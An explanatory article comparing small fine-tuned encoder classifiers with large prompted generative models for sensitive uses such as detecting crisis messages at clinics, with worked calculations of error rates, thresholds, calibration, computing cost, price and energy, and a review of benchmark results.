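# Small task-specific classifiers and large generative models in sensitive deployments

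## How a classifier and a generative model each produce a label

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use it to catch spam, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, and hospitals to find records that mention a tumour. Some clinics use it to find the few messages, among thousands of routine ones, in which a patient may be suicidal.

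Developers of such systems now choose between two kinds of model. The first is a small task-specific classifier, which they train on labelled examples of a single task. It is usually an encoder classifier, which has under 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reads the whole text at once and outputs one score per label. The second is a large generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which has billions of parameters or more and writes text. It needs no training for the task. The developer describes the task in words, and the model writes the label as its answer.

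The choice matters most in sensitive deployments, meaning uses in which errors harm people, the data are private, the people affected can challenge a decision, and true cases are rare. A missed crisis is the obvious harm, and an irrelevant detail can cause a system to miss one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI's health assistant showed its crisis message in all 16 responses to a written case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of 16 when the testers added normal clinical findings. False alarms also do harm because they take clinicians' time away from other people, and ordinary messages that could trigger them far outnumber real crises. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, followed 102,471 messages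 that patients of a US telehealth provider sent in October 2022, and only 0.55% were real crises.

Four criteria are relevant to the choice between a classifier and a generative model. Control covers who decides what counts as a crisis, where the messages go, and whether the model stays the same until the clinic changes it. Explanation is whether the clinic can tell a patient or a court why the system did or didn't flag a message. Cost includes labelling, hardware and the price per message. Evaluation is whether the clinic can use its own messages to measure the system's errors, both before and after launch.

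### The encoder route

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic, "I'm tired of being alive and nobody calls me back." Swaminathan and colleagues' system never scored a real message containing "tired of being alive" because the phrase was not on the list of crisis terms the system checked first.

An encoder first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the Google model that most later encoders follow, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The encoder turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and adds information about the token's position. It also puts a special classification token in front of the text.

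The vectors then pass through layers of attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from the others. From every token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new vector is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole text at once:

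Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing too large. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 of these operations running in parallel. In an encoder, attention runs in both directions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that a generative model uses a mask to hide later tokens from earlier ones, and an encoder leaves that mask out. So the vector for "tired" draws on "of being alive" to its right, and differs from the vector for "tired" in a note about a new blood pressure pill.

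The classifier now needs a single vector for the whole note. BERT takes the final vector of the classification token; another common choice is the average over all the tokens. A linear head, which is just a table of weights with one column per label, turns this pooled vector into one raw score per label. With two labels that is 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights. Softmax then converts the raw scores z into probabilities:

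p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If the note scores −1 for "crisis" and 2 for "no crisis", the probability of a crisis comes out at 0.047.

The head's weights start out random, so its output is meaningless until the model is fine-tuned. To fine-tune it, the developers run labelled messages through the model and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If clinicians had marked the note as a crisis, a probability of 0.047 for that label would give a loss of 3.05, while a probability of 0.9 would give 0.11. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Devlin and colleagues adjusted every weight in the model this way, though Jurafsky and Martin note that changing only the last few layers is often enough.

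Fine-tuning a classifier is a small job by current standards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical need at a few thousand labelled examples, and one of Google's AI chips could reproduce any result in the BERT paper within an hour, starting from the pretrained model. Most of the learning, including a good deal of English, happens in pretraining, before the model is trained on any crisis messages. BERT's developers hid or altered some of the words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides.

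### The generative route

A generative model receives the same note inside a prompt, which might also contain a definition of a crisis, a question about whether the note signals one, and an instruction to answer in one word. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no examples, and few-shot prompting if it includes a few labelled notes. Neither method changes the model's weights. If the clinic decides that domestic violence should count as a crisis, it can edit a sentence in the prompt, whereas with an encoder it would have to relabel data and retrain the model.

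In a generative model, tokens and attention work as before, except that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the training task is to predict the next token. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the loop that generates text. The model converts the vector of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. A selection rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. An encoder's head can output only the labels, whereas in a generative model "yes" competes with every other way to begin a reply, including "I'm so sorry to hear that".

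The simplest way to get the label is to search the written answer for it. This works with any model and allows a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers. However, it produces a label without a score, and the clinic needs a rule for replies that contain no label.

The label also depends on how the system selects a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Many systems instead sample at a "temperature" τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Barolo suggests temperatures of 0.3 to 0.7 for classification. If the model gives "no" 0.9 and "yes" 0.1 for a message, a temperature of 0.5 changes those to 0.988 and 0.012, so about one run in 80 on the same message returns "yes" instead of "no". Greedy decoding therefore looks safer for a clinic that may have to defend a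 decision later.

A clinic can also skip the text and read the probabilities at the point where the answer begins:

score = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

If "yes" has probability 0.06 and "no" has 0.90, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90) = 0.0625. The clinic can treat this score much as it would treat an encoder's output, but can get it only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities. If the model first writes a chain of thought arguing for "no", the probability of "yes" mostly reflects that argument. Typed decision models, a newer kind of general model, return probabilities over fixed options without writing any text.

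### Counting the errors

The same few counts describe the mistakes whether a classifier or a generative model produced the labels. Swaminathan and colleagues' system searched messages for crisis terms and passed the matches to a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model than an encoder. The table applies their published rates to a round 100,000 messages.

| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
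|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 536 | 276 | 812 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 99,174 | 99,188 |
| Total | 550 | 99,450 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags (536 of 550, or 97.5%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases (536 of 812, or 66%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the system flags (276 of 99,450, or 0.28%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 0.79. With several labels, macro F1 averages the F1 of each, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

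Accuracy is nearly useless here. The system labels 99.7% of messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.45% and miss all 550 crises. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* (2025) gives a more extreme example in which only 100 of a million tweets are relevant, so a classifier that always answers "no" is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

A false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless messages are counted. Swaminathan and colleagues report a specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) of 0.970, which implies a false-positive rate of 3%, ten times the figure above. The 3% applies only to the 9,795 messages that got past the list of crisis terms. In an earlier test, the same model at the same setting flagged 88% of the harmless messages. The developers had filled that test set with messages that patients sent in the week before a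 crisis, which they think were harder to distinguish from actual crisis messages. Before relying on a published error rate for any crisis detector, a clinic needs to know which messages it covers.

The threshold is the score above which the system flags a message. Swaminathan and colleagues set it at 0.01, so the note with a crisis probability of 0.047 goes to a human, even though the model rates "no crisis" about twenty times as likely. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would not have flagged the note. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so the system catches more crises but also raises more false alarms.

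A system that misses few hazards can raise many false alerts. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested small classifiers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and in combination, on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged 8.2% of the messages hazardous. Per 1,000 messages, one arrangement missed 12 hazards and raised 729 alerts, while another missed 5 and raised 878. In both, fewer than one alert in ten was for a real hazard, and clinicians would still have had to read most of the messages.

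Calibration is the match between stated probability and actual frequency. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 messages it scores at 0.2 are crises. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bands by score and averages the gaps between average score and actual frequency in each band, weighted by the number of messages in the band. Swaminathan and colleagues found that their model's scores between 0.1 and 0.5 were too high. A likely reason is that about a third of the 721 training messages were crises. A badly calibrated model may still rank messages in the right order, in which case a threshold the clinic has tested on its own data will work. Poor calibration becomes a problem when a nurse reads "0.4" on a screen as a 40% chance.

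### Size, architecture and training

When BERT, an encoder, appeared in 2018, it set records on eleven language tasks, and encoders became the standard tool for classification. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough generative model could do many tasks from a prompt alone, and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 most research attention shifted to generative models. Jurafsky and Martin now describe prompting as the most common way to use a pretrained model. Encoders remained in use but saw little new development. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) counts 90 million downloads of BERT's smaller version in March 2025 alone. The main update was ModernBERT, released in December 2024, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues describe in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). They trained it on 2 trillion tokens in sizes of 149 and 395 million parameters. It accepts 8,192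 tokens of input, while BERT accepts only 512, which a long medical record easily exceeds.

Size, architecture and training are separate choices, although this history encourages people to think of encoders as small and fine-tuned and of generative models as large and prompted. OpenAI's first GPT, also from 2018, was a generative model as small as BERT's smaller version, and its developers also fine-tuned it on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 and GPT averaged 75.1. The models were nearly identical in structure apart from the direction of attention, but their pretraining also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to attention alone. Weller and colleagues built a cleaner test using pairs of encoders and generative models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, that have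 the same data and layers and differ only in attention and pretraining task.

A developer can turn a generative model into a classifier with little work. One way is to replace the part that scores the vocabulary with a linear head attached to the vector of the last token, the only one computed from the whole message. Another is to fine-tune the model to write only a label. Some guard models, which check the messages going into and out of AI systems, work this way. Like a prompted generative model, a schema-conditioned encoder receives the names and descriptions of the labels along with the text, so its user can change the labels without retraining it.

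Studies commonly compare a fine-tuned encoder of a few hundred million parameters with a prompted generative model perhaps a thousand times larger. The two differ in architecture, size and whether they were fine-tuned on labelled examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. If the encoder performs better, the labelled examples may be the reason, and a small generative model fine-tuned on them might have done as well. If the generative model performs better, its size may be the reason, and a smaller model of the same kind could fail. A clinic with 5,000 labelled messages could fine-tune either architecture, but it couldn't learn which to pick from a study that fine-tuned only the encoder.

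## Calculations of computing cost, price and error rates

Some differences between a classifier and a generative model can be calculated without an experiment. The examples here assume a clinic that receives 100,000 messages a day, 500 of which signal a real crisis. That rate is close to the one Swaminathan and colleagues found.

### Computing cost

An encoder runs once per message, while a generative model runs once for every token it writes. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, turns this into a lower bound on the cost of a guard model that writes a chain of thought before its verdict:

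cost of guard / cost of encoder ≥ (T + 1) × (parameters of guard / parameters of encoder)

T is the number of tokens in the chain, and the extra 1 is for the verdict. In Na's LeanGuard experiment, which a later section covers, the guard has 1.24 billion parameters and the encoder has 395 million, a ratio of about 3.14. For a chain of 100 tokens, the result is 101 × 3.14, or about 317.

This bound assumes that the guard processes the whole message again for each token it writes, which real servers avoid. Later tokens can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server can store them, and each new token adds only one token's worth of work. The usual estimate for that work is two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), which makes the total about 2 × parameters × tokens. For a message of 512 tokens:

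- encoder: 2 × 0.395 billion × 512 ≈ 0.40 trillion operations
- guard: 2 × 1.24 billion × (512 + 100) ≈ 1.52 trillion operations

The ratio is about 3.75, mostly because of the guard's size. The guard still has to make 101 passes in sequence, because each token depends on the one before.

| Tokens in the chain | Published bound | Ratio of operations, with stored states | Sequential passes, guard against encoder |
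|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1 against 1 |
| 100 | 317 | 3.75 | 101 against 1 |
| 1,000 | 3,142 | 9.3 | 1,001 against 1 |

The ratio of operations determines the relative amount of computation, and so roughly how many messages a fully loaded machine can handle. Delay depends on the number of passes, because each pass has to read every parameter from memory. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum time per pass as 2P/B, where P is the number of parameters (at two bytes each) and B is the memory bandwidth. On the consumer GPU used in the paper, which reads 936 gigabytes per second, a pass of the 1.24-billion-parameter guard takes at least 2.65 milliseconds, and 101 passes take at least 0.27 seconds. That delay is acceptable in a clinic but might be too long for a robot.

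The figure of 317 is how many times more parameter data the guard reads from memory when it handles one message at a time (250 gigabytes against 0.79). A busy server processes many messages in the same pass, so they share the reading, and the ratio of computing resources used per message falls towards the ratio of operations. Each message still has to wait for the same number of passes.

Measured delays are consistent with these calculations. Sada and colleagues fitted Qwen3-8B, a generative model, with a classification head, and it labelled a product review in 91 milliseconds. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 3.4 times the parameters and wrote out its reasoning, took 13 seconds, about 140 times as long. Some of that time may have been queueing, because the larger model ran on a shared service.

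A prompted model also has to process more text. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) found that instructions and category names added 100 to 200 tokens to each text, which made the input two to three times as long. The server can store the states for the instructions too, since the instructions are the same every time.

### Price

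A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a commercial provider charges per token. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, give the monthly volume at which the two cost the same:

V* = c × h / p

Here c is the price of the GPU per hour, h the hours billed per month and p the provider's price per token. The GPU costs $2,241 a month at $3.07 an hour for 730 hours. The break-even volume is then 3.7 billion tokens a month if the provider charges $0.60 per million, and 14.9 billion if it charges $0.15.

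If a message takes 612 tokens, as in the example above, those volumes are about 200,000 and 800,000 messages a day. The clinic has 100,000, so at $0.60 per million tokens it would pay the provider $37 a day, compared with $74 for the GPU. With a more expensive model, the GPU would be the cheaper option. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $15 per million output tokens and puts typical input prices at about a fifth of output prices. At those prices, the clinic would pay the provider about $304 a day, and the GPU would be cheaper from about 24,000 messages a day. But the GPU would be running a different, open model, which may make more mistakes.

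The GPU also has to handle the volume. Olympio and colleagues estimate that a single GPU running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters can process 288 million tokens a month, and conclude that it can't reach either break-even point. That estimate looks too low. It works out at about 110 tokens per second, but they also measured 20 to 26 tokens per second for each of 200 simultaneous users, or over 4,000 in total. At 70% utilisation, that would be more than 7 billion tokens a month, enough to break even at $0.60 but not at $0.15.

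Most buyers have too little traffic to keep a GPU busy. Patil measured the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B on a GPU rented at $6.98 an hour. It came to $0.31 per million output tokens at 100 requests per second, $0.79 at 10, and $7.60 at one. The clinic's 100,000 messages a day average 1.16 per second, so it would be paying for a mostly idle machine. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) found a much lower break-even point, which Olympio and colleagues report as about 50 million tokens a month, but Patil points out that this result depends on full utilisation during working hours. Patil's comparison uses list prices, and providers' discounts for repeated instructions and for work that can wait raise the break-even point. A later section describes how Airbnb measured its own break-even point on real traffic.

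An encoder changes both h and c. Sada and colleagues ran DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, at 1,678 short texts per second, so it could label 100,000 in a minute. A hospital that searches its records for tumours overnight could rent a GPU for one hour. A crisis detector has to run all day, though it could share a machine with other software.

### Labels and staff

Inference prices leave out much of a classifier's cost. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that fine-tuned encoders were one to two orders of magnitude cheaper than prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but counted only inference costs, not the one-time cost of training.

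Suppose a clinician labels one message a minute and costs $60 an hour, so that 5,000 labels cost $5,000, and suppose that hosting the encoder costs $10 a day. The labels pay for themselves after:

days = labelling cost / (provider's daily bill − daily hosting cost)

The encoder would pay for itself in 17 days if the provider's bill is $304 a day, and in 187 days if it is $37. A clinic with only 1,000 messages a day would pay the provider between $0.37 and $3.04 a day, which is less than the cost of hosting the encoder, so the encoder would never pay for itself. If the clinic changes its definition of a crisis and has to relabel and retrain, the break-even period starts again.

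Rare cases make labelling even more expensive. A random sample of 5,000 messages would contain about 25 crises, and finding 500 would mean labelling 100,000 messages, or nearly 1,700 hours of work. Developers therefore tend to label messages that already look suspicious, which gives them more crises but a training set unlike the real traffic. Even with a generative model, the clinic would still have to label about 20,000 random messages to measure recall on 100 real crises.

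In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) modelled the use of generative models in security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. They included the cost of the time analysts spend checking the model's answers and redoing the wrong ones, and most of the configurations they simulated lost money. Profit depended mainly on whether the model was accurate enough to work without checks, and much less on its price. At typical alert volumes, the GPUs for a self-hosted model cost more than the model saved.

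### Rare cases

If the clinic's system has a recall of 90%, it finds 450 of the 500 crises and misses 50. The other 99,500 messages are harmless, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces 995 false alarms, and a rate of 5% produces 4,975.

| | 1% false-positive rate | 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crises found | 450 | 450 |
| Crises missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 995 | 4,975 |
| Precision | 31% | 8% |
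| F1 on the clinic's messages | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| F1 on a test set that is half crises | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The last row shows why benchmark scores need careful interpretation. On a balanced test set the two systems score almost equally well, but in the clinic one raises 3,980 more false alarms every day. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the clinic would need a false-positive rate of about 0.45%, and measuring a rate that low with any confidence requires a test set with thousands of harmless messages.

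False alarms can also cost far more than the model. If a nurse takes two minutes to read each flagged message, the 1,445 flags at the 1% rate take 48 hours to read each day. At $60 an hour, that costs $2,890 a day, nearly ten times the larger of the two provider bills. At the 5% rate, the daily cost is $10,850. A more expensive model could easily be worth its price if it raised fewer false alarms at the same recall.

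### Setting the threshold

The clinic can derive its threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed crisis. If a message has probability p of being a crisis, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Swaminathan and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 would imply a ratio of 99 if their scores were true probabilities.

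Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% adds 3,980 false alarms. If one missed crisis is as bad as 100 false alarms, these are as bad as about 40 missed crises. The change is therefore worth making only if the system catches at least 40 of the 50 crises it was missing, which would raise recall from 90% to 98%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and training on a sample with too many crises makes the classifier's probabilities too high. Suppose a third of the training messages were crises, compared with 0.5% of the clinic's messages. If crisis messages and other messages each look the same in training as in the clinic, the odds of a crisis in the clinic are about a hundredth of what the classifier's score implies. A score of 0.5 then means a real probability of about 1%, so the right threshold on the raw score is about 0.5. A clinic that set it at 0.0099 would flag messages with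 as little as a one in 10,000 chance of being a crisis. A later section covers experiments on whether real models' probabilities are calibrated.

A clinic that doesn't trust the probabilities can instead choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on its own labelled messages. If a model returns only a written label, without a score, the clinic gets one combination of recall and false alarms, which it can change only by rewording the prompt or switching models.

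### Energy per request

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the energy used to produce one label ranged from under one joule to over 13,000. The AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, publishes GPU energy per 1,000 requests and tested its text classifiers in February 2025. Zschache and Hartwig, of the German Environment Agency, measured the energy various models used to sort 189 public comments on nuclear waste storage into 14 topics. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for longer answers on heavily loaded servers. The table converts all three sets of results to joules per text or answer.

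| Model | Output | Joules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | scores | 0.8 | AI Energy Score |
| BERT-large | scores | 3.3 | AI Energy Score |
| T5-11B | written label | 100 | AI Energy Score |
| Linear model on an encoder's vectors | scores | 2.3 | Zschache and Hartwig |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | written label | 106 | Zschache and Hartwig |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | written label | 927 | Zschache and Hartwig |
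| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | reasoning, then label | 1,517 | Zschache and Hartwig |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | reasoning, then label | 13,373 | Zschache and Hartwig |
| Qwen 3 32B | chat answer, about 630 tokens | 95 | Chung and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 32B | reasoning on a problem, about 7,000 tokens | 2,192 | Chung and colleagues |

Model size explains only part of the variation in energy use. In the AI Energy Score's table, a version of GPT-2 with a classification head used about as much energy as an encoder of similar size, so a small generative model isn't wasteful in itself. T5-base, which writes its label as text, used more than four times as much energy as BERT-large, even though T5-base is the smaller model.

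Energy use also depends heavily on how busy the server is. Qwen 3 32B used less energy to write a whole chat answer than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B used to write one label. Chung and colleagues ran up to 512 requests together, while Zschache and Hartwig's run took 0.19 seconds per text, which suggests that it processed only one or a few at a time. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token to between a third and a fifth. A clinic that handles about one message per second on its own GPU would be nearer the high end of energy use per token.

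Estimates of how much energy reasoning adds vary widely. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Fortune (2025) reported a factor of 30 from an AI Energy Score study. Yang and Armour's tests included hard mathematics and coding, where a model may write a lot even with reasoning off, which probably explains part of the gap. Zschache and Hartwig's figures are more relevant to classification. In their tests, the reasoning versions of Llama 8B and 70B used about 14 times as much energy as the ordinary versions, which wrote only the label.

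*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy from parameters and tokens instead of measuring it, but Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they write puts 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Their figures cover only the GPU, and they cite measurements from Google in which total energy, including idle machines and cooling, was about 1.7 times that of the active chips. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, however, argues that many public estimates are too high because they extrapolate from small tests and miss the efficiency of large deployments.

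For the clinic's 100,000 messages a day, DistilBERT would use about 22 watt-hours, and the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model about 370 kilowatt-hours. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a third of a cent for DistilBERT and $56 for the reasoning model. Both amounts are small next to the $2,890 for nurses to read the flagged messages.

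## Comparisons on public benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how many mistakes each kind of model makes comes from public benchmarks, which are collections of texts labeled by human annotators. Researchers typically train an encoder on one part of a collection, describe the task to a generative model in a prompt, and score both on texts the encoder hasn't seen.

In 2024 the encoders were clearly ahead. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared fine-tuned models of 125 to 435 million parameters with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four political tasks. The best fine-tuned models were 92% accurate in classifying the tone of *New York Times* coverage of the economy, compared with 87% for GPT-4. The best fine-tuned model was 94% accurate in judging whether tweets supported Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the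 US Supreme Court, compared with 61% for the best prompted model. On how strongly nationalist parties opposed the EU, the figures were 92% and 38%, although always answering "moderately" would have scored 83%. The gains from fine-tuning levelled off after 200 to 500 labelled examples.

The result for the fourth task is probably wrong. The models had to decide whether German political texts expressed anger, and the three prompted models were right only 15 to 20% of the time. Random guessing gets 50% on a yes/no question, so they can't have scored this low by chance. If someone swapped the two labels during scoring, the real figures would be 80 to 85%, fairly close to the best fine-tuned model's 89%.

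### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Valdes Gonzalez ran a larger comparison in February 2026 on four standard English datasets. IMDB contains film reviews and SST-2 contains short passages about films, each labelled positive or negative. AG News has news articles on four topics, and DBPedia has short descriptions of 14 kinds of thing, such as companies, villages and plants. The encoders were BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more data. Their training sets ranged from 25,000 labelled texts (IMDB) to 560,000 (DBPedia). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a prompt with either no examples or one example per label, and had to answer with only the label's number. The table gives macro F1, averaged over three runs.

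| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| DistilBERT | 92.7 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o, one per label | 96.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 96.5 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one per label | 96.5 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 98.4 |

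The encoders beat the generative models by about three points on AG News and half a point on DBPedia, and BERT tied with Claude on SST-2. But on IMDB, even GPT-4o without examples beat every encoder, and Claude made about a third fewer mistakes than RoBERTa. One possible reason is the 512-token limit of BERT and RoBERTa, which cuts off the end of a long review.

| Dataset | Cost per million requests: encoders | GPT-4o | Claude | Median delay in ms: encoders | GPT-4o | Claude |
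|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | $12–33 | $843–1,538 | $1,175–2,120 | 235–622 | 345–395 | 1,313–1,315 |
| SST-2 | $5–8 | $192–387 | $327–600 | 98–147 | 326–377 | 1,109–1,394 |
| AG News | $6–10 | $276–904 | $441–1,272 | 108–197 | 332–411 | 1,003–1,435 |
| DBPedia | $7–11 | $463–1,903 | $752–2,702 | 133–206 | 406–417 | 1,127–1,128 |

The encoders ran on two ordinary processor cores without a GPU, and their cost excludes idle time. They weren't always faster, since GPT-4o's median delay on IMDB was shorter than BERT's or RoBERTa's. The slowest 5% of GPT-4o's requests on this dataset took at least 0.55 seconds without examples in the prompt, compared with 1.47 seconds for RoBERTa. This is an exception to Valdes Gonzalez's argument that the slowest requests are a particular weakness of prompted models.

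### A ranking formula that barely counts accuracy

To turn these results into a recommendation, Valdes Gonzalez ranks the models by a single score:

U = (F1 / cost) × exp(−delay / τ)

Here the delay is the median, and τ represents the delay the user can tolerate (250, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds). DistilBERT ranks first on every dataset at every value of τ, even on IMDB, where it has the lowest F1.

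With τ at 500, DistilBERT's score on IMDB is 92.7 / 12.44 × exp(−235 / 500), or about 4.7. BERT scores 1.4, RoBERTa 0.8 and GPT-4o 0.06. Half the reviews are positive, so a coin flip would have an F1 of about 50. With DistilBERT's cost and delay, it would score 2.5 and rank second, ahead of BERT and RoBERTa. At the same cost and delay, even a classifier with an F1 of 2 would beat GPT-4o. This happens because F1 on IMDB varies by only 4% between the best and worst model, while cost varies by a factor of 170.

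A more sensible comparison includes the cost of mistakes. Per million IMDB reviews, RoBERTa makes about 51,600 mistakes and costs $33, while Claude, prompted without examples, makes about 35,500 and costs $1,175. Claude therefore avoids 16,100 mistakes for an extra $1,142, or about 7 cents each. A film website might not pay that. In the clinic example, a false alarm takes up $2 of a nurse's time, so at those error rates Claude would be well worth the extra cost. On the other three datasets, the best encoder was at least as accurate as the best prompted model and far cheaper, so it is the better choice whatever a mistake costs.

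### Sentiment and guideline-based labels

Other studies also found that prompted models did best on sentiment. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) tested four tasks in eight languages, using 32 datasets. GPT-4 and Aya Expanse, an open model with 8 billion parameters, judged the sentiment of tweets better than a classifier trained on all the labelled tweets. The trained classifier did better at the other three tasks, which were identifying the topic of a Bible verse, the domain of a voice assistant command, and the command's purpose, especially where there were many categories (up to 60).

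*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned encoders with nine prompted models on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. Across the test sets, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3 out of ten, GPT-4o 2.4 and the encoders 3.2. On sentiment in parliamentary speeches, only GPT-3.5 and a small DeepSeek model were consistently worse than the encoder. On the topics of news and speeches and the genres of web pages, the encoders beat most of the prompted models. The encoders were also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds per speech compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. Most of the other prompted models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, which is 30 to 70 times as long as the encoder. The paper incorrectly gives this as three to seven times.

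The likely explanation is that people broadly agree on what "positive" and "negative" mean, and pretraining exposes a generative model to a vast number of opinions. Many other labels depend on rules that one group of annotators followed. One example in Valdes Gonzalez's AG News prompt is a report that Apple will open a second shop in Japan. A reader could easily call that business, but the dataset labels it science and technology. An encoder trained on 120,000 AG News articles can learn these rules, while a model given only the topic names has to guess them.

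Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues explain their results similarly, but their evidence for this explanation is weak. A generative model wrote the training labels for their topic encoders, so those encoders can't have learned the rules from human annotators. The South Slavic test sets for web genres left out difficult texts, which probably helped the encoder.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) provides better evidence. The study replaced the models in 24 published papers with Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe, which received each paper's label definitions but no examples. Jev matched the original model on all 8 test sets where the original hadn't trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Where Jev did worse, the most common cause (18 of 34 test sets) was an annotation rule that the label's name didn't express. In one hate-speech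 dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A language model drafted these diagnoses and one of the researchers checked them, so the exact count of 18 is uncertain.

Writing the unstated rules into the questions raised scores by 2.5 points in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests. An automated search that used labelled examples to improve the questions raised scores by 14.4 points. It therefore seems that unstated rules are only part of the problem and that labelled examples contain a good deal that is hard to put into a sentence.

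Each clinic also sets its own definition of a crisis. "I'm tired of being alive" might count at one clinic, while another might require some sign of a plan. Crisis detection may therefore resemble hate-speech labeling more than film-review classification, although the medical comparisons in a later section are a better guide.

### Unequal access to labels

In most of these comparisons, the encoder had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and the prompted model had few or none. On DBPedia, the encoders trained on 560,000 labelled texts, while the longest prompt contained 14. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) found that BERT did better on German climate news, and says the likely reason is that BERT had thousands of examples while the prompt had eight.

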